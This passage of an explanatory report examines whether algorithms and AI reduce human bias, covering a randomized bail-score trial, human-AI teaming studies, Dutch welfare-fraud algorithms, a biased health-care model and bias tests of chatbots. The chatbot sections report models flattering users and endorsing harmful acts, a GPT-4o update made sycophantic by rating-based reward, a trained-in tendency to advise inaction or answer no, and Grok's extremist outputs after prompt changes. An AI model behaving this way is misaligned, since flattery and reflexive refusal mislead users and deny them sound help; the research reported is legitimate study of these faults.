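| Commissioner did not see them | 58% | 19% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable benefit. In cases with the scores, 28% of defendants committed a new crime, compared with 27% without them. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

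They offer two likely explanations. The PSA separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seemed to change little. They estimate that the kind of bail would affect the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect forecast would have had little effect on the rest. More accurate predictions don't necessarily make decisions more useful, which is easy to overlook when researchers score only the predictions.

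Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to study a different question, whether the scores helped the judge pick the right people for cash bail. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature release, and a signature release as a mistake if the defendant went on to misbehave. Nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature release. But the hearings with scores were chosen at random, so both sets of hearings had about the same share of people who would misbehave if released, and the two sets can be compared.

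For example, suppose that in each set 25 of 100 defendants get cash bail. Among those released on a signature, 10 misbehave when the judge has no scores and 8 when the judge has them. Both sets contain the same number of potential offenders, so in the hearings with scores, two more of them must be among the 25 on cash bail, and two fewer people must be on cash bail needlessly. Researchers can work this out without knowing the total number of potential offenders.

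They applied the method to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it, but the overall share of mistakes did not change. When shown the recommendations, the judge did not reliably pick the right ones to overrule.

The PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%, and many of the extra cases would have been unnecessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate its errors within a range, because the records do not show how defendants on cash bail would have behaved if released unconditionally. Even so, the judge did better if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone who misses court. For new violent crime, the judge did better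 even if needless bail is considered only about a third as bad as wrongly releasing someone who commits one. Below these thresholds, the data cannot show which is better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge, and it made more mistakes overall. But Llama 3 is old by 2026 standards, and it had only a dozen facts about each defendant, whereas the judge heard from lawyers. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do with a full file.

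Differences between the two programs help reconcile the Dane County and New York results. The New York program found complex patterns in a very large set of local records, while the PSA adds up a few facts in the same way everywhere. The PSA's recommendations were also harsh partly because of the local formula, and a county could make them milder by raising the score at which they call for cash bail. The main difference is that the New York program made hypothetical decisions, while the PSA gave advice in real cases. At one hearing that PBS Wisconsin describes, the prosecution wanted $300 in bail from a man with several pending cases who had once missed court. The commissioner said it was "a close call" and released him in line with the PSA. If the PSA's advice affects mostly close calls like this one, it will change the overall results only slightly.

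*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that every eligible defendant in custody in Dane County would get a PSA from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final results came out. The county deserves credit for running a trial at all, but this timing supports the pessimists' worry about the officials who buy corrective AI.

### People and AI together

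Most proposals for AI in courts and hospitals keep a person in charge, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results typically vary), a fairly large gain. But they did worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever of the two was better alone.

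Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. Participants got advice from an AI system with the same accuracy in each task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong, and the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. With the reviews, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but they rejected enough good advice to do worse than the AI alone. Across all the experiments, when the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with using the AI alone. When the person was better, adding AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who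 are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly found that, among people who predict world events, better forecasters were also better at spotting when a model would help.

Designers have tried to help people decide when to trust a system by showing its reasons or its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. People and AI working together did worse on choices between fixed options, such as bail, than on open-ended work such as writing, where they showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. The experiments varied widely and predated today's models, and many used online workers instead of professionals.

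The finding means that leaving the final decision to a person may cause more errors where AI is more accurate than the official. A court could still accept those errors for the sake of legitimacy, because a defendant can question a judge and appeal against her reasoning, but it should not expect the judge's presence to improve accuracy as well.

Automation bias is one reason why the combination can fail. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to mention, although their instruments showed them. Students without the aid missed about 3%. Professionals are vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came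 from an AI. When the rating was right, experienced and inexperienced radiologists were both right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

If Kentucky's judges ignored good scores, they made the opposite mistake, and doctors can do the same with language models. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with ordinary reference tools scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The cases were written summaries, which suit a language model better than seeing a patient in person does, but the doctors who had GPT-4 clearly failed to get its full benefit.

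Dividing a task between people and AI may succeed where AI advice does not. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few for a firm result. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening has since tried this with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, AI sent most low-risk scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% less reading work than standard screening, without a significant rise in false alarms. Bail decisions are harder to check, because a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

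People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, comparing AI with today's unaided experts will understate how much an institution depends on AI after a few years of using it.

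## Dutch welfare-fraud algorithms

Welfare agencies use programs similar to bail tools to decide whose claims to investigate, and claimants may never learn that a program selected them. In the Netherlands, the national tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud during the 2010s, with help from a program that treated foreign citizenship as a warning sign. The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a fair program for a similar task but abandoned it after a three-month pilot.

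### How the tax authority selected families

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. About 583,000 households received it by 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The state pays the benefit in advance and checks afterwards, which leaves it open to fraud. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians demanded a crackdown.

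In 2013 the tax authority adopted what it called a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked:

1. Developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and drew up several dozen risk factors.
2. The program gave each new application points for every factor that applied, and added them up.
3. It approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The tax authority stopped paying these families while it investigated.
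4. The official saw that the score was high but not why.

The program also adjusted itself as it processed more cases. It looked for applications similar to ones that officials had already marked as incorrect. Like arrest records in bail cases, these marks were an imperfect proxy, and any prejudice in them would have affected the scores.

The designers also included citizenship as a yes-or-no factor, and applicants who were not Dutch got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because a foreign parent would score higher than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical file. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. Some press accounts, including one that the AI Incident Database reproduces, instead name dual nationality and low income as major risk indicators.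 The tax authority did unlawfully keep records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, but these citizens would still have counted as Dutch on the factor that Amnesty International describes.

Officials also profiled people without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, at least 97% of whom had nothing to do with the alert. In another case, they stopped payments to families who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that officials had been disproportionately harsh to 232 of these families.

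### How small errors became large debts

A family selected for a check could lose its entire benefit over a missing signature or a late payment towards the childcare bill. Selection would have done limited harm if officials had only corrected the mistakes they found.

Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The state covers up to 96%, or €19,200, and the parents owe the other €800 but pay only €600. Under a proportionate rule, the state might count €19,800 of the cost as valid and reclaim €192. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would have owed the full €19,200, a hundred times as much. A rich family that made the same mistake would have owed about €6,700, because the state covers only a third of its costs.

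Another rule stopped some parents from repaying the debt in instalments. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, which disqualified her. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes, jobs and marriages.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud controls. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, puts much of the blame on lawmakers. They made parents estimate their own income and bear the risk of getting it wrong, left out a hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions, and did not make clear how to interpret the article that officials used as the basis for the all-or-nothing rule.

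| | Contribution to the harm |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Paid benefits in advance, wrote an unclear repayment rule and allowed no exceptions for hardship |
| Risk model | Chose many of the applications that officials checked, and rated foreign citizens as riskier |
| Tax officials | Stopped payments, demanded everything back and refused to explain |
| Courts | Upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019 |

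The law and the way officials applied it probably did more damage than the model. Without the model, officials would still have bankrupted families whose mistakes they found by other means, as they did with the childminding agency's clients. If repayment had been proportionate, a biased model would mostly have caused unfair checks, delays and small debts. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. But the model affected who suffered, and it let officials act on suspicion without having to justify it.

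### Why appeals failed

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer, so they could not correct the mistake or prepare a defence. When parents went to court, judges accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, did not abandon the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former National Ombudsman, argues in *‘De grondbeginselen van de rechtsstaat zijn geschonden’ als ‘verschrikkelijk ongeluk’* that lawmakers, officials and judges were too close to one another to act as checks.

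The data protection authority also struggled to get the facts. It received a tip in April 2017 that the tax authority was selecting foreign parents for extra checks. The tax authority denied this in July, but in April 2019 the director of its benefits division admitted that its answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator needed four written demands and two site visits to finish its report, which it published in July 2020. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* quotes the regulator's chairman, who complained that the tax authority had misled the regulator several times.

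In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch lower house concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It faulted the cabinet, parliament itself, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority, as Nextens reports. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The same four parties formed the next government a year later, under the same prime minister.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that sum or more, at a cost of at least €570 million. Nearly 70,000 had applied by the time registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had accepted more than half of them as victims. Many waited years for a decision. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. The state has since dropped the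 all-or-nothing rule and plans eventually to pay childcare providers directly, so parents no longer run up these debts.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check to screen applications for welfare, the city's basic income support. Staff normally read each application and send doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant in or visit them at home. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening in a way that led to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It also wanted the program to be less biased than its staff.

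Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent eight months testing Smart Check with the city's cooperation. Its account describes safeguards that the tax authority's model lacked. Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background. The model let staff see how much each fact added to the score. Nobody lost money because of a score alone, since an investigator still had to find something wrong. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in a public register, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights.

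Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias, because other facts about a person can act as proxies for nationality. The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's main measure of fairness was the share of all applicants in a group whom the program wrongly flagged. The program was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch citizenship, and for people with a non-Western nationality the risk was almost double. The city's own staff wrongly investigated foreigners slightly less often than Dutch citizens, so automation had introduced a bias against foreigners that the existing process did not have.

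The city tried to correct this by reweighting its training data, which came from past investigations. Suppose investigators had marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. A program trained on these records will treat traits typical of non-Western applicants as signs that someone is worth investigating. To break the link, developers can count each of the 60 marked non-Western files as 5/6 of a file and each of the 40 unmarked ones as 5/4, which gives 50 of each. For Western applicants, they swap the weights, counting marked files as 5/4 and unmarked ones as 5/6. Both groups then look equally risky in the training data.

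On the old applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the program became more unfair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. It also did worse on other definitions of fairness, the same conflict that arose with COMPAS.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted program on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The program was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city carried out more investigations, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those its staff had ordered before. In late November the city announced it was shelving the program.

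The program flagged too many people because investigators had marked more than half of the training files as worth investigating, while staff flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have solved this by raising the score at which the program flagged someone. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. The three-month pilot may also have been too short to measure differences between groups precisely. The program replaced staff completely, so the city had no current human decisions to compare it with. The city could have assigned half the applications to staff at random, much as Dane County did with its bail hearings.

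Some critics thought the city should not have tried at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner, had informally advised Amsterdam for almost two years when he heard of the plan to put every welfare application through an algorithm. He was shocked, according to *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, a translation of Braun, Geiger and Guo's (2025) report for *MIT Technology Review*. The wider dispute continued in May, when a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, 2026).

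### Whether biased algorithms are easier to fix than people

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, draws a more hopeful lesson from two studies he helped to run. In the first, researchers sent employers fictitious CVs that differed mainly in whether the name sounded Black or white. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more interview invitations. The study took months of covert work, could not show which employers were at fault, and left no obvious way to change them. The second study examined a biased health-care algorithm. The researchers could in effect test it on hundreds of thousands of patients, and they soon had a prototype that fixed the problem.

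American health systems use programs of this kind to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one such program using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The program did not use race, but among patients whose scores were at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

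The cause was the program's target, future medical costs, which its makers used as a proxy to find the patients with the greatest need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust keep people away from doctors. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked only those predictions would have called it fair.

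Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three programs on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each program rated highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
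| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. A better-known result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. In it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill.

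The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction shows a change in the program's scores, not in patients' health. The new target may also retain some bias, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded illnesses. Still, few attempts to reform human judgement have achieved a comparable gain. The hospital's doctors, who could choose patients for the programme themselves, had barely corrected the problem. Of the patients they chose, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

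*AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, an essay by David Moschella for the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that an AI system need not be unbiased to be worth using, as long as it beats the available alternatives. That is a fair standard, and Smart Check failed it. Moschella thinks better data will usually correct AI bias, as it has in facial recognition. But developers can check whose face is in a photo, while Amsterdam's training labels recorded whether an investigator had thought a case worth pursuing, which the city admitted was subjective. The health-care researchers could replace a bad proxy with a better one because hospitals already had laboratory results and diagnoses. A welfare office could get better labels by investigating a random sample of applicants, but that would mean intruding on many people it had no reason to suspect.

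Bias is also easy to find only with access to the program. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect because their designers have to specify things that a human decision-maker can leave vague. But they say this depends on changes to the law, and Mullainathan wants developers to preserve their data for well-funded public auditors. The Dutch regulator had legal powers and still needed three years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. The EU's AI Act will require records and human oversight for welfare systems like these, but legislators postponed those requirements to December 2027.

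### Scale, appeals and trust in machines

Rachel Thomas, a mathematician who teaches machine learning, had already answered a similar argument in *Harvard Business Review*. She accepts that people are badly biased, but objects that institutions use algorithms differently from how they use human decision-makers. They often apply one program to a whole population, partly because it is cheap. She cites a student with bipolar disorder who applied to several shops for a summer job packing groceries. The shops all used the same personality test, and all rejected him.

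Inconsistent managers might have given him a chance. If ten managers decided independently and each had a 60% probability of rejecting him, all ten would reject him only about 0.6% of the time. A single program used by all ten would reject him everywhere if it rejected him once. Noise is unfair to people with identical cases, but it can also keep one mistaken rule from shutting someone out completely.

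Thomas also objects that institutions often provide no proper appeal. In Arkansas, a program cut Tammy Dobbs's home care by 20 hours a week, and nobody could tell her why. Only a lawsuit revealed that the software contained errors affecting people with cerebral palsy, which she has. Thomas suspects that officials leave out appeals because they believe algorithms are objective and don't make mistakes, and because appeals would reduce the savings they hoped for.

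The childcare scandal supports her point about explanations, but it also shows that a formal right of appeal can fail when judges share the officials' assumptions. Moschella agrees that people may need a way to challenge decisions that nobody can explain, and that it should be at least as good as what they had before AI. Even a good appeals process may not gain the trust of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which offering benefit recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly. The Dutch parents had good reason for such distrust, since most of them needed a parliamentary inquiry to clear their names.

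## Chatbots tested for bias and flattery

Programs used in bail and welfare decisions each answer one narrow question, while a chatbot will answer almost any question from anyone, including whether to report a colleague or end a marriage. If language models were less biased than people on such questions, they could give millions of users better advice at little cost. In tests, recent models avoid several well-known human errors, but they have other biases and tend to side with the user.

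### How bias gets into a model

Training begins with a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. A model that learns to predict this text also picks up the prejudices and bad reasoning in it, along with whatever opinions are common online.

The developer then has people compare pairs of answers and trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes it more helpful, but raters also like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

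Instructions can bias a model much faster than new training can. Developers put a system prompt, usually hidden from users, at the start of every conversation. Changing it can alter the model's answers the same day. Governments can also give companies instructions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to restrict certain content themselves, and a regulator can punish those that fail.

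### Moral dilemmas and inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether language models share this bias. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people.

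According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people in the cooperation problems chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps others.

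The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. For example, a model might say no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call, which is the opposite advice. On dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two phrasings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

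Cheung and colleagues found evidence that both habits come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version trained only to predict text did not. A rater who sees one answer at a time could easily miss the problem, because they cannot tell that the model would contradict that answer if the question were reversed.

If the pessimists are right that institutions act too late, a bias toward inaction would be a serious fault in a chatbot that advises governments. It would tend to answer no whether an official asked about introducing a rule or repealing one.

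In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test, with 218 dilemmas and 13 models. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model counts as biased if it recommends doing nothing both times, since doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. The rate of such answers ranged from 6% to 55%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% in a small model to 11% in a large one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 had rates between 11% and 25%.

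These rates do not show how newer models compare with people, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to provoke the bias and did not give them to a human comparison group. GPT-4o had the lowest rate but was one of the four models that leaned heavily towards inaction in the earlier study, so the results depend a great deal on the choice of dilemmas. A model with a low rate can also have the opposite fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended inaction both times in only 6% of the pairs but action both times in 23%, which is just as contradictory.

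### Human errors that newer models avoid

The newest models do best on questions whose answers they can calculate. For example, suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of being ill. People often neglect the base rate, the 1%, and guess a figure close to 90%.

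In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models problems built on figures like these. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were nearly perfect. They also avoided hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. When they were told the outcome and asked to estimate its probability as if they didn't know it, they gave slightly lower figures on average than they had before learning it. Jhang also cites a study of the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland, which was to judge two events together more probable than one of them alone. GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

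These improvements are real, but the tests favoured the models. The scenarios about base rates were new, but textbooks explain the method, and Jhang set out the figures neatly. In a small pilot with older models, Qwen3-8B's answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points when the figures were part of a story.

Models have done worse on business decisions that no formula can settle. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2025 and including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 such decisions. Each decision had a plain version and one with an irrelevant feature known to sway people. An irrelevant number pulled all seven models' estimates towards it, by the equivalent of about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Describing a choice as a gain or a loss also changed their answers, though in the opposite direction from people's. This overcorrection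 still means that irrelevant wording affected the models' advice. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help. Only five decisions tested each bias, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that models' biases in clinical recommendations were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors. But a model without such biases might not give better advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many of models' biases are shortcuts that usually work, much as Gigerenzer argues about people's. Someone would have to decide which biases a model should keep.

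### Flattery

Sycophancy is harder to measure than a base-rate error because requests for personal advice seldom have a correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, therefore compared models' answers with human judgements. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, and kept only those in which readers had blamed the writer. On average, 11 leading models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts described in another set of messages. Reddit's readers can be wrong, though they judge from the same one-sided account as the models.

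The researchers then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version the researchers had made sycophantic, and the rest to one more willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, where 804 people read about invented conflicts. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the result.

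Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so we don't know how many participants later apologised. They also had no control group without a chatbot, so the difference could come partly from the franker version improving people's judgement. Participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on customers' ratings will therefore tend to make them more sycophantic, even if nobody at the company wants that.

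On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users were soon posting examples of it praising absurd business plans and reckless decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial had seemed to like the update and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so it released it.

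OpenAI says that GPT-5, which it released that August, gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Some customers missed the warmth of the older GPT-4o so much that the company restored it for paying users within days. Developers can evidently reduce flattery, but they face a small version of the race problem, because a company that does so may lose users to one that does not.

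### Political slant

Most independent tests have found that chatbots lean left. David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most of the chatbots scored left of centre. Paul Röttger and colleagues objected in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that multiple-choice questionnaires force models to take positions they might not take in conversation, and that small changes in wording alter the results.

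Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025) by asking about 10,000 Americans to judge models' written answers to political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to see a leftward slant, and telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant they perceived. These ratings measure what Americans consider neutral, which may differ from what is accurate.

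Developers have published their own tests for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic gave models matched requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and checked whether both got equally good help. Its own models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model as the grader, although two rival models scored slightly higher than its own. OpenAI reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias, partly because few conversations are about politics.

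A chatbot's slant can influence people without any deliberate attempt to persuade them. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* reports a Yale study in which chatbots' answers about historical facts shifted people's opinions, even when the information was accurate. The effects were modest, but the researchers think they could build up in frequent users. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries were more positive.

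In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build in. The order covers only what the government buys, and companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model. But the government is a very large customer, so a company may find it easier to sell everyone the version that officials approve. The order also defines neutrality by listing only one side's errors, which sets a precedent for the next president to do the same to the other side.

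Elon Musk's xAI has shown how quickly a company can change the views its chatbot expresses. In May 2025 the chatbot, Grok, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July it instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and removed the instructions that it said had caused the posts.

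These changes did not always have the effect that xAI wanted. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By July the answers to more than half had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left. Even clumsy control is a problem for the argument that AI could correct human bias, because whoever controls a chatbot can change what it tells millions of users in an afternoon. A minister would have to persuade or replace ten thousand human advisers to change their opinions, and people would notice. Grok's users noticed mainly because the results were so crude.

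### Proposals for a moral adviser

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers before chatbots could hold a sensible conversation. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, describes one based on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every relevant fact and is perfectly impartial and consistent. The adviser would imitate this judge but apply the user's own moral principles. If a user cared about animal suffering and local jobs, for example, it could compare farms and recommend where to buy eggs.

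This would correct a user's ignorance and inconsistency without telling her what to value, so it respects her freedom more than the biomedical treatments Savulescu had discussed. But it would help a bigot follow his principles as much as it would help anyone else. Its makers could limit which principles it accepts, though their values would then partly replace the user's. The proposal also depends on consistency, which a model lacks if its advice changes when somebody rephrases the question.

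In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that the user of such an adviser would have little to do after entering her principles and might never get better at moral reasoning. They proposed a Socratic assistant that would supply facts, ask what the user means by a word such as "fair", and point out where her beliefs conflict, but leave the conclusion to her.

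Such an assistant is now easy to build. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes a trial that included a chatbot instructed to help people reflect on a problem instead of telling them the answer. This could counter one effect of flattery, since a good question can bring up the other person's point of view. But whoever designs the questions also chooses which beliefs to challenge, so a biased assistant could steer a user without stating an opinion.

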